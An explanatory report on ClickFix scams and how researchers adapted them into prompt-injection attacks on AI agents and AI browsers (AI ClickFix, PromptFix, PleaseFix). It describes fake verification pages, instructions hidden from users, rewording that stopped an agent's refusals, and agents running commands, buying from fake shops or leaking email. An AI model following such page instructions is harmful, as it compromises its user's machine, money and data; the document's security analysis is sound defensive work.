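# ClickFix and fake verification lures aimed at AI agents

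## How ClickFix deceives people, and how a computer-use agent works

ClickFix is a scam in which a web page, posing as a CAPTCHA or an error message, gets a visitor to paste and run an attacker's command. A CAPTCHA is a test, such as ticking a box, that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Criminals have used ClickFix since late 2023, mostly to install programs that steal passwords and other data. In 2025, security researchers began adapting it to AI agents, which read a screen and operate a computer or browser for a user, and found that some agents also followed the page's instructions.

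### One ordinary encounter

A person follows a search result to the website of a real small business that attackers have broken into. The usual page appears for a moment, then a page that looks like a check by Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, replaces it. The fake page has a box to tick to confirm that the visitor is human. In an August 2025 analysis of ClickFix, Microsoft describes a criminal group that had been delivering its malware by email before it switched to this method in March 2025.

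When the visitor ticks the box, a small wheel spins, as it would on a genuine check, and a script writes a command to the clipboard, where the computer holds whatever the user last copied. The page then lists a few more verification steps: hold down two keys to open the Run dialog (a small Windows box that launches whatever is typed into it), press two more to paste, and press Enter. This runs a command that the visitor didn't type or knowingly copy, and probably didn't read. The command usually downloads a larger program from the attacker's server. In security, the payload is the part that does the attacker's work once it runs, whether that is the command itself or a file it brings in. The lure is the page, message or dialog that persuaded the visitor to act.

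Victims reach the lure in different ways. In June 2025 Microsoft observed a campaign that began with an email about a problem with the recipient's US Social Security statement. The senders used a hijacked Brazilian domain and put links to the agency's real social media accounts in the footer. The email's button went through a Google advertising address, which hid the true destination from anyone who hovered over it. The button led to a blurred copy of the agency's home page with a CAPTCHA pop-up in front of it. People who followed the steps installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support program that can give an attacker full control of a machine. In another campaign, victims reached the lure by pressing play on a pirated film. The advertising redirects used in that campaign could send tens of thousands of people to scam pages in a day.

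The lure can be something other than a CAPTCHA. Early versions imitated a browser crash or a Word document that would not display. *Fake CAPTCHAs are tricking users into running malware on their own devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) also lists meeting problems and software-update notices, based on research by the security firm Barracuda. Researchers adapting lures for agents have mostly used fake verification pages, which pose as a CAPTCHA or some other identity or security check.

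### Why people go along with it

Almost everyone who uses the web has ticked verification boxes hundreds of times, and a modern check often requires only the tick and a short wait. Microsoft attributes ClickFix's success to people's readiness to resolve minor technical problems without much thought. Attackers try to keep the task looking minor. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) describes fake Booking.com pages that open with a photo puzzle in which the visitor must select every picture of a bucket. The puzzle is only for show, since the same photos appeared in the same order on every page the analysts examined. SC Media's *New ClickFix attacks feature ‘self-infection’ videos* describes another lure with a timer, an instruction video and steps specific to the visitor's Mac. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix told SC Media that the technique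 also exploits people's wish to fix a problem themselves instead of reporting it to their IT department.

The attack also hides what the command does. The page's script silently copies the command to the clipboard, and attackers scramble it so that a victim who looks at it will learn little. Microsoft found commands that include a fake confirmation, styled as a CAPTCHA reference number, which can reassure a victim who glances at the pasted text. Microsoft thinks attackers chose the Run dialog because most of their targets don't know what it is for. An office worker may therefore follow an instruction that a system administrator would recognise as absurd.

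ClickFix is also hard for security software to detect because the user performs the dangerous step. Browsers and antivirus programs check for pages that start a suspicious download or exploit a software flaw, and a ClickFix page does neither. It puts a command on the clipboard, much as many legitimate pages copy text when someone presses a "copy" button, and the user then pastes and runs it in a trusted part of the operating system. To security software, this looks much like a user launching a program on purpose. The command typically uses tools built into Windows, which often load the payload straight into memory without saving a program file for a scanner to inspect. Pogorelec notes that CAPTCHA pages can also keep automated scanners from reaching the malicious part of a site.

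ClickFix gets past the checks between the web page and the machine, but it leaves traces. Windows keeps a history of what people have launched from the Run dialog, and Microsoft tells investigators to look there. Monitoring can also catch a built-in tool that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar server. Most descriptions of ClickFix as invisible come from companies that sell ways to detect it, so they call for some caution.

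Genuine CAPTCHA services never ask anyone to run a system command, as TechSpot's *Microsoft warns fake CAPTCHA is tricking Windows users into running malware* (2026) points out. Knowing this, and remembering it during a fake check, would protect people from nearly all of this deception, but it is hard to establish how many do.

### History and scale

Researchers first saw ClickFix in October 2023. Recorded Future considers it a successor to an older scam in which hijacked websites prompted visitors to install a fake browser update. Microsoft first saw it between March and June 2024, in email campaigns by a group it tracks as Storm-1607. In May, one of these campaigns sent tens of thousands of messages about invoices and payments to organisations in the United States and Canada. The attachment opened a page that imitated Microsoft Word and showed an error message, with a button for instructions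 on how to fix it.

Those early lures sent people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, programs for typing commands. Terminal shows a warning when someone pastes several lines at once. Microsoft believes the warning put victims off, and attackers switched to the Run dialog. But that box accepts only about 259 characters. By August 2026, Microsoft was describing a variant, TerminalFix, that sends victims back to PowerShell or the older Command Prompt, where longer scripts run more reliably.

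On Apple's computers too, attackers responded to a warning in one program by switching to another program without one. ClickFix had spread to macOS by 2025, with pages that detect the visitor's operating system and adjust their instructions, and lures for Linux appeared the same year. In March 2026 Apple added a feature that checks commands pasted into its Terminal and warns about suspicious ones. Within weeks, attackers had a version that opens Script Editor, another Apple program that runs commands. Palmer (2026), in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*, reports that the security firm ReliaQuest saw attackers use this method to deliver Atomic Stealer, which takes browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

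ClickFix users include the Russian state group APT28, a North Korean group, and criminals who break into networks and sell the access, according to Recorded Future. SC Media reports that less skilled attackers can buy kits that generate the lure pages. The most common final payload in Microsoft's investigations was Lumma Stealer, which steals passwords and other data. The stolen passwords sometimes include those of website administrators, which lets attackers take over legitimate sites and host new lures on them.

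Estimates of how common ClickFix is vary widely because each security company counts what reaches its own customers or products. In the best-known estimate, from Microsoft (2025), ClickFix was the initial way in for 47% of the attacks that the company's threat-hunting service, Defender Experts, notified customers about in the year to June 2025. Phishing came second at 35%. The surge in ClickFix had begun in November 2024. In the same report, the Microsoft teams that investigate breaches traced only 28% of them to phishing and social engineering of all kinds combined. According to Beardslee, ClickFix attacks rose by 517% in the first half of 2025 and made up nearly 8% of all blocked attacks. These figures can all be correct because notifications, confirmed breaches and blocked attempts are different things. Microsoft's 47% is not ClickFix's share of all cyberattacks.

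The 2026 figures need the same care. Blackpoint Cyber's *Blackpoint SOC Threat Pulse* (2026) attributes more than 30% of the incidents that the company handled between 1 January and 25 June to ClickFix-style access. Vega's *ClickFix in Q2 2026* (2026) found ClickFix activity at more than half of the firm's customers in the second quarter, but that is a much lower threshold, since one attempt anywhere in an organisation is presumably enough to count. Palmer reports that ReliaQuest ranked ClickFix as the leading means of delivering malware from March to May. The newest figures, from Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), are more modest. In the third quarter, 19% of ransomware cases began with malware, which mostly arrived through ClickFix, while 28% began with attackers exploiting a service exposed to the internet, double the share three months earlier. ClickFix is therefore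 one of the main ways that attackers get into organisations.

The damage can still be large. Attackers used ClickFix in the 2026 ransomware attack on Berlin and to break into the network of the Dutch municipality of Epe, where a badly secured emergency account then gave them much wider control.

### What an agent does between one click and the next

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It combines a model like those used in chatbots, able to take in both images and text, with an ordinary program that developers usually call the harness. The model cannot move a mouse by itself, so the harness carries out the actions the model outputs and sends back the results.

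Suppose the user asks the agent to find out when the town library closes on Saturdays. The two parts then go round a loop:

1. The harness takes a screenshot, or extracts the text and buttons of the current web page.
2. It sends this to the model, together with the user's request and a record of the steps so far.
3. The model produces an action: a click at a certain point on the screen, some text to type, a key combination.
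4. The harness performs the action, waits for the screen to change and takes a new screenshot.

The loop ends when the model produces an answer, or a question for the user, in place of another action.

The library errand might take ten rounds. In one of them, a screenshot shows a cookie banner covering the page. The agent wasn't told to expect it, so the model has to work out from the banner's words which button will close it. Working this way lets agents handle websites their developers have never seen, but it also means that an agent learns what an obstacle is and how to get past it largely from the page that put it there.

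A desktop agent can carry out every step of the ClickFix sequence. It can tick a box, press the keys that open the Run dialog, paste, and press Enter. An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages and acts on them for the user. It runs the same kind of loop as a desktop agent but works inside web pages, often in accounts where the user has already logged in. It usually can't open the Run dialog or a terminal, so an attacker has to get it to take some other harmful action, such as a download or a purchase. Microsoft (2026) found AI browsers in daily use at more than 40% of the organisations in its data.

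In the first step of the loop, an agent that works only from screenshots sees roughly what a person would see, while one that reads the page's underlying text may also take in words that the page's styling hides from people.

### The request and the page reach the same model

In the second step of the loop, the model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which the system breaks text and images. It chooses its next action based on the whole sequence. Developers label which parts are their own rules, the user's request, and the results of screenshots, and they train the model to rank the user's wishes above anything it finds on a page. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the ranking is a learned tendency that nothing enforces.

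Other software has a firmer defense against this sort of problem. Attackers used to slip commands into the search boxes of websites, and the databases behind the sites would execute them. Programmers dealt with this by sending the site's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no equivalent separation inside it. Anything it reads can influence its next action, which for an agent is a click or a keystroke on somebody's computer.

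Attackers can use this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an AI system reads so that it does something its user did not ask for. It is called "indirect" because the attacker leaves the instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document instead of typing them to the system. The effect can last beyond one task because some agents keep notes between tasks. In the summary of its 2026 security report, Microsoft warns that an attacker who can put content where an agent reads it can often get it into the agent's memory too, and reports that email was the main route its testers saw.

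An agent that ignored all instructions on web pages could not do most of its job. It needs them to fill in a form correctly, for example, or to enter an emailed code on a genuine login page. An instruction is an attack if following it harms the user or departs from what they asked for, and the wording alone may not reveal that. A ClickFix page is hard to recognize because it presents its instructions as a short check that visitors must finish to continue their task. The page doesn't need to mention AI, so a lure that a criminal wrote for office workers can give an agent instructions without any changes.

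### CAPTCHAs and the handoff

Websites use genuine CAPTCHAs to keep out programs that register thousands of fake accounts, buy up concert tickets or guess passwords. An agent is also a program, and a website can't easily tell whether it is making a harmless library enquiry or sending spam.

Software has been able to solve many image-based CAPTCHAs for years, so the puzzles are no longer much of a barrier, and whether an agent attempts them is largely up to its developer. A developer whose agent solved every CAPTCHA on request would in effect be running a CAPTCHA-breaking service for anyone with an account. It would also be overriding the wishes of the people who run the websites its customers depend on.

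In a handoff, the agent stops and asks its user to complete a step meant for a human. The agent can carry on afterwards. OpenAI trained Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025, to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs.

Developers adopted the handoff mainly out of consideration for websites, and the protection it gives against fake verification pages is partly accidental. It depends on the model recognizing what it sees as a CAPTCHA, so a fake error message or a check that claims to be meant for AI systems may not trigger it. If the agent does stop, the user still faces the lure. They return to a task they started, find a verification page blocking it, and have good reason to want it gone, while the command may already be on the clipboard.

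## AI ClickFix: the paste-a-command trick tried on a desktop agent

In May 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an AI agent could carry out the whole ClickFix sequence itself, from reading a fake verification check to running the attacker's command. He called the attack AI ClickFix and presented it on 15 May in San Francisco at SAGAI, a workshop on secure AI agents that IEEE held alongside its annual security symposium (IEEE, 2025). Nearly everything known about the test comes from *AI ClickFix*, a post he published later that month on his blog, Embrace the Red.

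Rehberger wanted to know how methods that attackers already use on people would work on agents, and ClickFix was an obvious one to try. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides for a talk that December, Rehberger (2025) names five hacking groups that have used it, most of them linked to governments.

### An earlier attack with no disguise

Rehberger had already hijacked the same kind of agent, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, without any fake check. He asked the agent, which runs on the user's own machine, to open a web page containing little more than a request to download and launch a "support tool" that was actually malware. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger recalls that Claude clicked the link but couldn't find the downloaded file. It searched for the file, changed its permissions to make it executable, and launched it. Seconds later he had remote control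 of the machine. The page hadn't mentioned the search or the permissions, so Claude had worked out those steps itself.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report of this attack as "Informative", saying that its disclaimer already highlighted the risk. But when he told the company on 26 May 2025 that Claude Code, its programming agent, could leak data through commands it ran without asking the user, Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity and reported a fix on 6 June. The company seems to have treated the hole in the list of approved commands as a bug, but an agent obeying a malicious page as a known limitation for users to guard against.

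A plain request had already got Claude to run a stranger's program, so a fake verification check may not have been necessary. AI ClickFix tested the narrower question of whether a trick designed for people would also work on an agent, and how much of it an attacker would have to change.

### From the dialog to the calculator

For AI ClickFix, Rehberger used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, on a Linux desktop. ChatGPT wrote the web page, and he adjusted its styling by hand. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that the test began with a user asking the agent to visit the page. The agent then did the following:

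1. It read a dialog that asked whether the visitor was a computer, with a button for showing instructions.
2. It clicked the button. A script on the page wrote a command to the clipboard, and a short list of steps appeared.
3. It looked for the terminal icon pictured in the first step, found it on the desktop and clicked it to open the terminal.
4. It pressed the keys that paste text into that terminal, then Enter. The command downloaded a second script from Rehberger's server and ran it.

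The page's last instruction was to click an "OK" button. On a criminal's page, the button would take the visitor to the site they expected, so that nothing seemed wrong. Here it led to the logo of Rehberger's blog.

The downloaded script opened the computer's calculator, which security researchers often use as a harmless stand-in for malware. The harmless payload does little to weaken the result, because the agent ran the script from an unfamiliar server without looking at its contents and would have run one that stole passwords just as readily.

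The user's request matters more. A person who encounters ClickFix usually wants to get past the check to something else, such as a hotel booking or a film. Rehberger's agent was only asked to visit a page, so it might reasonably have taken the page's instructions as its task. The test doesn't show how the agent would have behaved if it had a specific task to finish.

### The version with nothing hidden

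Embrace the Red mentions "a few variations", nearly all of which worked. In the one it describes, the page displayed the command as ordinary text and asked the agent to type it into the terminal. Rehberger writes that this also worked "pretty well".

Rehberger's variant is simpler than the main one and does not hide the command, because an agent that types a command has to read it and reproduce it character by character. Claude complied even though the command was visible. Attackers who target people, by contrast, try to hide the command. The University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks* shows a page aimed at Mac users, with a "copy" button beside what looks like a Cloudflare verification number. The button copies the real command instead.

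Claude probably saw the command in the clipboard version too. If it pasted in one action and pressed Enter in the next, the screenshot taken in between would have shown the command. The post doesn't say whether Claude mentioned it.

### The two versions side by side

Rehberger kept the order of the scam used on people and changed a few details. The table shows what each stage requires of a person and of an agent.

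| Stage | What it needs from a person | What it needs from an agent | What Rehberger changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the page | Following an email, an advertisement or a link to a hijacked site | Opening an address | The user sent the agent to the page, so the test skipped this stage |
| Accepting the check | Taking it for a routine test of being human | Carrying on without handing the page to the user | The question and the label on the button |
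| Filling the clipboard | Ticking a box or clicking a button | Locating the button in a screenshot and clicking it | Nothing of substance |
| Opening a program that runs commands | Pressing a shortcut without knowing what it is for | Matching a picture to an icon on the desktop | He added a picture of the terminal icon |
| Running the command | Pasting it without reading or understanding it | Pressing the right keys in the right window | He used the paste shortcut for his own terminal |
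| Afterwards | Not becoming suspicious | Nothing further | Nothing of substance |

The picture of the icon gives a desktop agent something to look for in a screenshot. It was probably a convenience, since Rehberger doesn't say that the attack failed without it, and he suggests that a page could detect the visitor's operating system and show the matching keyboard shortcut.

Rehberger's test suggests a difference between human and AI targets. Criminals had switched from sending people to a terminal to sending them to the Run dialog, but Rehberger could send Claude straight to a terminal and show it what one looked like. The verification check was the only part of the page he had to disguise differently for the test.

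Rehberger also had an advantage that a criminal would lack, because he had installed the terminal program that his instructions assumed, with its particular icon and paste shortcut. An attacker would have to guess or detect which terminal program was on a stranger's desktop. An agent may cope with a mismatch better than a person would, as Claude did when it couldn't find the downloaded malware, but Rehberger doesn't report testing the instructions with a different terminal program.

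### Why the refusals stopped

Claude sometimes refused. In the first version of the page, the dialog asked whether the visitor was human and had a button to begin a validation. Rehberger changed the question to whether the visitor was a computer, and relabelled the button to say it showed instructions. After that, according to Embrace the Red, the refusals "seemed to pretty much entirely disappear".

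Rehberger guesses that Claude took the first page for an ordinary CAPTCHA, which it is trained to hand over to the user, and went ahead with the reworded page because it no longer looked like one. This fits what happened. As far as the post shows, the command and the steps for running it stayed the same. If Claude had refused the first time because running an unknown command from a web page is dangerous, it would have had just as much reason to refuse after the change. More likely, it was following a rule about CAPTCHAs that happened to stop a dangerous action.

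That is an inference from behaviour, and other explanations are possible. By early 2025 security companies had written a lot about fake CAPTCHAs that ask people to paste commands. A model trained on such text might have recognised the first page as a known scam and missed the second because its question was unfamiliar. Or honesty may have played a part, since Claude would have been lying if it confirmed it was human but not if it confirmed it was a computer. Under either explanation, Claude was still reacting to the wording of the page rather than the command. But the two explanations would call for different fixes, and the post doesn't quote the refusals, which might have helped to decide between them.

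Chance is harder to rule out. Refusals were rare from the start, and Rehberger gives no counts. If Claude had refused one time in ten with the old wording, ten runs in a row without a refusal would happen about 35% of the time even if the new wording made no difference. It would take 29 such runs to bring that probability below 5%. A better experiment would test both wordings with a plainly harmless command and a plainly destructive one, running each combination many times. If refusal rates changed with the wording for both commands, the handoff explanation would be much stronger.

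Two other findings in Rehberger's slides also support this inference. When he tried to make Claude Code send data to an outside server, it sometimes refused if the address belonged to a service well known for security testing, but it always complied when he used his own address, which had no such association. When he tried to make Devin, another company's programming agent, expose a user's files on the internet, it often refused if a single page contained all the instructions, but it consistently complied when he split them between two pages. The harm was the same in each comparison, and only the address or the number of pages changed. These are again one researcher's observations without counts, so they strengthen the inference somewhat but don't settle it.

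### What one demonstration can support

AI ClickFix is a proof of concept, so one success is enough. It shows that an agent running on a leading model of early 2025 could go from a web page to running a command without any further action by its user, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen. Rehberger writes that the attack "repros well", meaning that it works again when repeated, but the phrase doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate, and he names only one model. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since Rehberger designed the page, prepared the desktop and sent the agent to the right address.

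He showed the attack again at a conference in Lisbon in September 2025 and in his December talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Germany. In *39C3*, heise online reported on the "Are you a computer?" dialog from that talk. Both showings were his own, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

### The entries in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and security teams widely use its catalogues as a shared vocabulary. Its ATLAS catalogue covers attacks on AI systems. It separates tactics, an attacker's aims at each stage, from techniques, the methods used to achieve them. It also includes case studies that break individual attacks down into tactics and techniques.

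AI ClickFix is one example of "AI Agent Clickbait", a broader technique that MITRE added to ATLAS on 25 November 2025. The technique covers deceptive web content that baits computer-use agents or AI browsers into actions such as clicking buttons, copying code or opening particular pages. MITRE attributes these attacks to the way agents interpret a page's content and visual cues, and says they can end with the agent running malicious code on the user's system. The security company Zenity (2026) lists the technique among its contributions to ATLAS.

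The case study on AI ClickFix followed on 31 March 2026. MITRE divides the attack into eight steps. In the first three, the attacker gets access to ChatGPT, makes the page and the script, and puts them online. The fourth is the agent's visit to the page, which MITRE classes as a "drive-by compromise", a long-established term for attacks that begin when someone opens a web page. The fifth, clickbait, covers only the question that drew the agent into the dialog. MITRE classes the instructions that followed as indirect prompt injection, the sixth step. The seventh is misuse of the agent's tools to paste and run the command, and the eighth is the compromise of the machine.

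This breakdown shows how many separate things have to go right for the attacker, and that AI ClickFix is mostly a combination of known methods. MITRE assigns the pasting step to the privilege escalation tactic, even though the command gains no special rights on the computer. The label makes more sense from the attacker's side, since a web page can't normally run commands on a visitor's machine, and here the page's author gained that ability through the agent.

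MITRE labels the case study an "exercise" rather than an "incident" and rates the technique's maturity as "demonstrated". The next level up, "realized", is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. Neither entry adds to the evidence that the attack works, because the case study's only reference is Rehberger's own post. The *AI Agent Clickbait* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, repeats the definition. It doesn't yet list any artifacts, which are the entries D3FEND uses to connect an attack to countermeasures.

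### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of AI ClickFix on a model from 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and developers have since had time to train their agents against such lures, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current agents. Researchers have published related tests, but none that address the same question.

*AgentHijack* (2026) is the closest in outcome, as it also tries to get a desktop agent to run terminal commands through content on a web page. In its main scenario, a user asks for help installing a program, and the agent consults a technical page containing an image the attacker controls. The researchers compute a pattern in the image that pushes the model towards a particular action when it processes the screenshot. An agent that resists every fake check could still be vulnerable to this attack, because the image contains no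 request for it to judge.

Other tests are closer in method because they rely on persuasion. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested 11 leading models on simulated scams, using 320 tasks in Chinese and English. The attacker poses as someone the user trusts and tries to persuade the agent over several messages. Every model complied at least some of the time, with rates from 16.9% to 84.3% on the Chinese tasks. The agents could have checked the attacker's story through another channel, such as the user's contacts, but did so in fewer than 32% of cases.

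*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) reports attack success rates for three newer models acting as personal agents, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the attacker. The attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash. The Opus 5 figure can't be used as a current success rate for AI ClickFix, because persuading an agent in conversation is a different task from getting it to follow three steps on a web page. But it makes it unlikely that newer models are immune to deception in general. The rate for GLM 5.3 Flash was also about three times that for Opus 5, so a result for one model, as in Rehberger's test, is a poor guide to the rest.

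## PromptFix: fake CAPTCHAs with instructions hidden for AI browsers

The instructions Claude followed on Rehberger's desktop were visible to anyone watching. Three months later, the security company Guardio tested a fake CAPTCHA with instructions that only an AI agent would read. Guardio called the method PromptFix and presented it as ClickFix for the AI era. Guardio mainly tested it on Comet, an AI browser from the AI search company Perplexity. According to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*, Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month, and Guardio published its results on 20 August.

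### From the doctor's message to the download

Guardio's *Scamlexity* illustrates the attack with a scammer who sends the victim a message that seems to come from their doctor's office, with a link to recent blood test results. The victim asks Comet to handle it. Comet follows the link and reaches a CAPTCHA, which a person would see as a single checkbox.

Comet should have stopped there, since its developers had programmed it to hand CAPTCHAs to the user. But the page also contained a text box hidden by its styling. The researchers had written in it that this was a special "AI-friendly" CAPTCHA, which an agent could solve for its user by clicking a button. The button, too, was visible only to the model, according to CTech's *The new fraud frontier*. Comet clicked it, and the browser downloaded a file.

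The file was harmless, but Guardio points out that a criminal could have used malware instead. Guardio calls the result a "drive-by download", a term for malware that reaches a computer without its owner's knowledge. But a downloaded program normally does nothing until someone opens it, and Guardio doesn't report that Comet did. In Rehberger's earlier test, Claude found the downloaded program and launched it. A criminal using PromptFix would probably need the victim to open the file, though someone who had asked for their blood test results might well open a new file that appeared afterward.

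Guardio told The Hacker News (2025) that PromptFix also worked on ChatGPT's Agent Mode, which clicked the button as instructed. The damage was limited because the file downloaded to a virtual environment separate from the user's computer. That separation would protect less against the other harms Guardio mentions, such as emailing personal details or sharing files from cloud storage, if the user had logged the agent in to those accounts.

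Guardio doesn't say how many times it ran PromptFix or how often Comet clicked. Guardio also sells scam protection, and its report promotes its own detection engine. Like AI ClickFix, PromptFix shows that an attack was possible on the products available at the time, but not how reliably it worked.

### What the person sees and what the agent reads

A ClickFix page made for people has to show its instructions, and Rehberger's page had to as well, because his agent worked from screenshots. PromptFix hides its instructions from the person but leaves them readable to the agent, so a user glancing at Comet's window would have seen an ordinary checkbox. The usual advice about ClickFix, never to paste a command from a website, wouldn't have helped the user either, because there was no command to paste.

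This is possible because content hidden from view can still reach an agent, as Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. An agent that used only screenshots would have seen only a checkbox on Guardio's page and, if it behaved as intended, handed it to the user.

In a later study, *AgenticBlabbering*, Guardio intercepted the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers and found that Comet normally used a screenshot first and could then request a version of the page as labelled blocks of text. Hidden instructions would presumably reach Comet only if it requested the text.

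Hiding the text keeps the user from noticing it, but may do little to persuade the agent. Guardio doesn't describe a version with the same words in plain view, so its test can't separate the effect of concealment from the effect of the story. Rehberger's fake check had worked with nothing hidden. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a test on Comet that hid instructions without using a fake check. The instructions sat in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. The user only asked for a summary of the page, but Comet followed the instructions to look up the user's email address and start a login with it. PromptFix combines hidden instructions with a fake check, though an attacker can use either alone.

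Rehberger and Guardio also got past the handoff in different ways. Rehberger changed his dialog until Claude apparently no longer took it for a CAPTCHA, while Guardio kept the CAPTCHA and told the agent that the usual rule didn't apply to it. An agent that recognises every CAPTCHA would be safe from the first approach but could still fall for the second, unless it also ignores any exceptions a page claims to make.

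PromptFix also requires much less of the agent. Claude had to find a terminal, paste a command into it and press Enter, while Comet only had to click one button, which every AI browser does constantly. The attacker gains less, though, because the file has only been downloaded, whereas the terminal command has already run.

### A reason to help

PromptFix's hidden text appeals to the agent's aim of helping its user quickly, whereas many older prompt injections order the model to ignore its previous instructions. Guardio says of its approach, "We don't try to glitch the model into obedience." The agent doesn't have to abandon its errand, because clicking the button looks like the way to complete it.

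The wording differs, but PromptFix is still indirect prompt injection. Guardio also wasn't the first to try a helpful-sounding reason on Comet. Testers had already done so in an audit that Perplexity commissioned before the launch.

Attackers still use direct commands. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages containing prompt injections. Most of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. In 4,180 of the pages, the injection tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Fake verification requests appear in 788, or about 2%. The researchers, several of whom work at Perplexity, added fake verification as a category because they had often seen it on live sites.

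Their collection doesn't reliably show how often attackers hide the text. It lists only 586 pages under "hidden text", but the researchers required each injection to be visible in every version of its page, including the screenshot. They moved any injection that wasn't, or eventually dropped the page, so one hidden as thoroughly as Guardio's would not have stayed in the collection unchanged.

### The fake shop and the bank email

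Guardio also tried two scams that needed no hidden text. For the first, it used Lovable, an AI tool for building websites, to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt. The researchers opened the shop in Comet and asked the browser to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet found the watch, put it in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. Guardio said there were plenty of signs that the shop wasn't Walmart's.

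In other runs Comet refused because something seemed suspicious, or paused and asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs fell into each group, so someone choosing an agent can't tell whether Comet would pay half the time or one time in fifty. Reporters for iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* tried shopping with Comet themselves. It filled a cart but wouldn't enter personal or payment details. That fits the runs in which Comet paused, but it doesn't show which behaviour was typical.

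For the second scam, the researchers sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking the address. It then treated the fake login page as genuine, asked the user to enter their credentials and helped fill in the form.

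The Hacker News and iTnews make this test sound worse than it was by saying that Comet entered the login details by itself. In Guardio's account, the user was still involved at the end but had lost most of the chances to spot the fraud. They had never seen the sender's address or decided whether to click, and the login page had reached them through an assistant they trusted. The same problem could affect a handoff.

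Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites that Comet's underlying browser checks, blocked neither site. The shop was brand new, and the phishing page was not yet on the list. Safe Browsing would not have warned a person using an ordinary browser either.

### What Perplexity knew, and what it did next

Perplexity had already seen a fake CAPTCHA work on Comet. Before the launch, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser. The audit took place in April 2025, and the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the results. In each test, the user asked Comet to summarise a page the auditors controlled, and the auditors tried to steal the user's Gmail messages.

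On one of the auditors' pages, a supposed abuse-prevention check required the agent to visit a second page, copy all the text there and submit it. The second page forwarded the browser to Gmail, where the user was logged in, so Comet copied and submitted the user's own email. The auditors had added assurances that the site would discard the data, along with a threat of a 24-hour lockout. In another test, Comet sent the emails to a fake "validator" that was supposed to check pages for safety and that returned a message saying the content was safe.

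Trail of Bits found that Comet was more likely to follow instructions when they seemed to belong to a security measure. Some of the auditors' other tests put pressure on the agent. In one, they used a fake system warning that it risked being shut down if it failed. This worked only while the warning contained accidental spelling mistakes, and once the auditors corrected them, Comet recognised the warning as fraudulent. Small changes in wording can decide these tests, so a single success or failure proves little about the next version of the same page.

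Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch." But Guardio's fake CAPTCHA worked on Comet four months after the audit and about a month after the launch. Perplexity had probably dealt with the auditors' specific pages without making Comet resistant to the general trick. iTnews asked the company to comment on Guardio's findings but printed no reply, and Perplexity doesn't seem to have answered them publicly elsewhere. Perplexity has continued to work on the problem, and Polley is one of the researchers behind *BrowseSafe++*.

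Guardio hasn't published a rerun of PromptFix, but *AgenticBlabbering* tests Comet on a refund scam. The user asks the browser to log in to a pet shop's website and submit a refund form, but the site is a phishing page. The researchers made the first version deliberately crude, and Comet warned that it looked like phishing. A program then read Comet's intercepted reasoning, removed whatever Comet had found suspicious from the page, and tried again. Comet's warnings became milder and more specific. In the third version, it flagged a security notice and the combination of urgency and claims of trustworthiness. It accepted the fourth version, entered the login details and reported that it had submitted a refund form that didn't exist. The whole process took less than four minutes.

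A banner assuring visitors that their data was safe helped expose the first page as malicious, whereas similar assurances had accompanied a successful attack in the 2025 audit. This may be a sign of progress, but the pages were too different for a proper comparison, and Comet's caution lasted only three rounds.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, testing agents running on seven models with 1,024 tasks. Injections in their original wording succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of the tasks. When other AI models revised each failed injection using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in all, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and 95.41% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. Rates were lower for every model when the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, with 7.90% for Sonnet 5. These figures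 cover every kind of injection, and the agents weren't Comet, but they suggest that Guardio's 2025 page would often fail against newer models if an attacker copied it word for word, and that an attacker with time to revise it would do much better.

### PleaseFix

In 2026 the security company Zenity introduced a similar name, PleaseFix, for a family of attacks on AI browsers. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* covers Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The attacks have little in common with the original ClickFix scam, although Zenity calls PleaseFix the ClickFix of the agentic era.

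One of them starts with a calendar invitation that looks like a normal meeting request. The user asks Comet to accept it. Instructions hidden in the invitation send the browser to the attacker's site, where it finds a second set of instructions. Comet then reads private files on the user's computer and sends their contents to the attacker, while the meeting request appears to go through. The attacker can also get the contents of a password manager this way if the user has left it unlocked.

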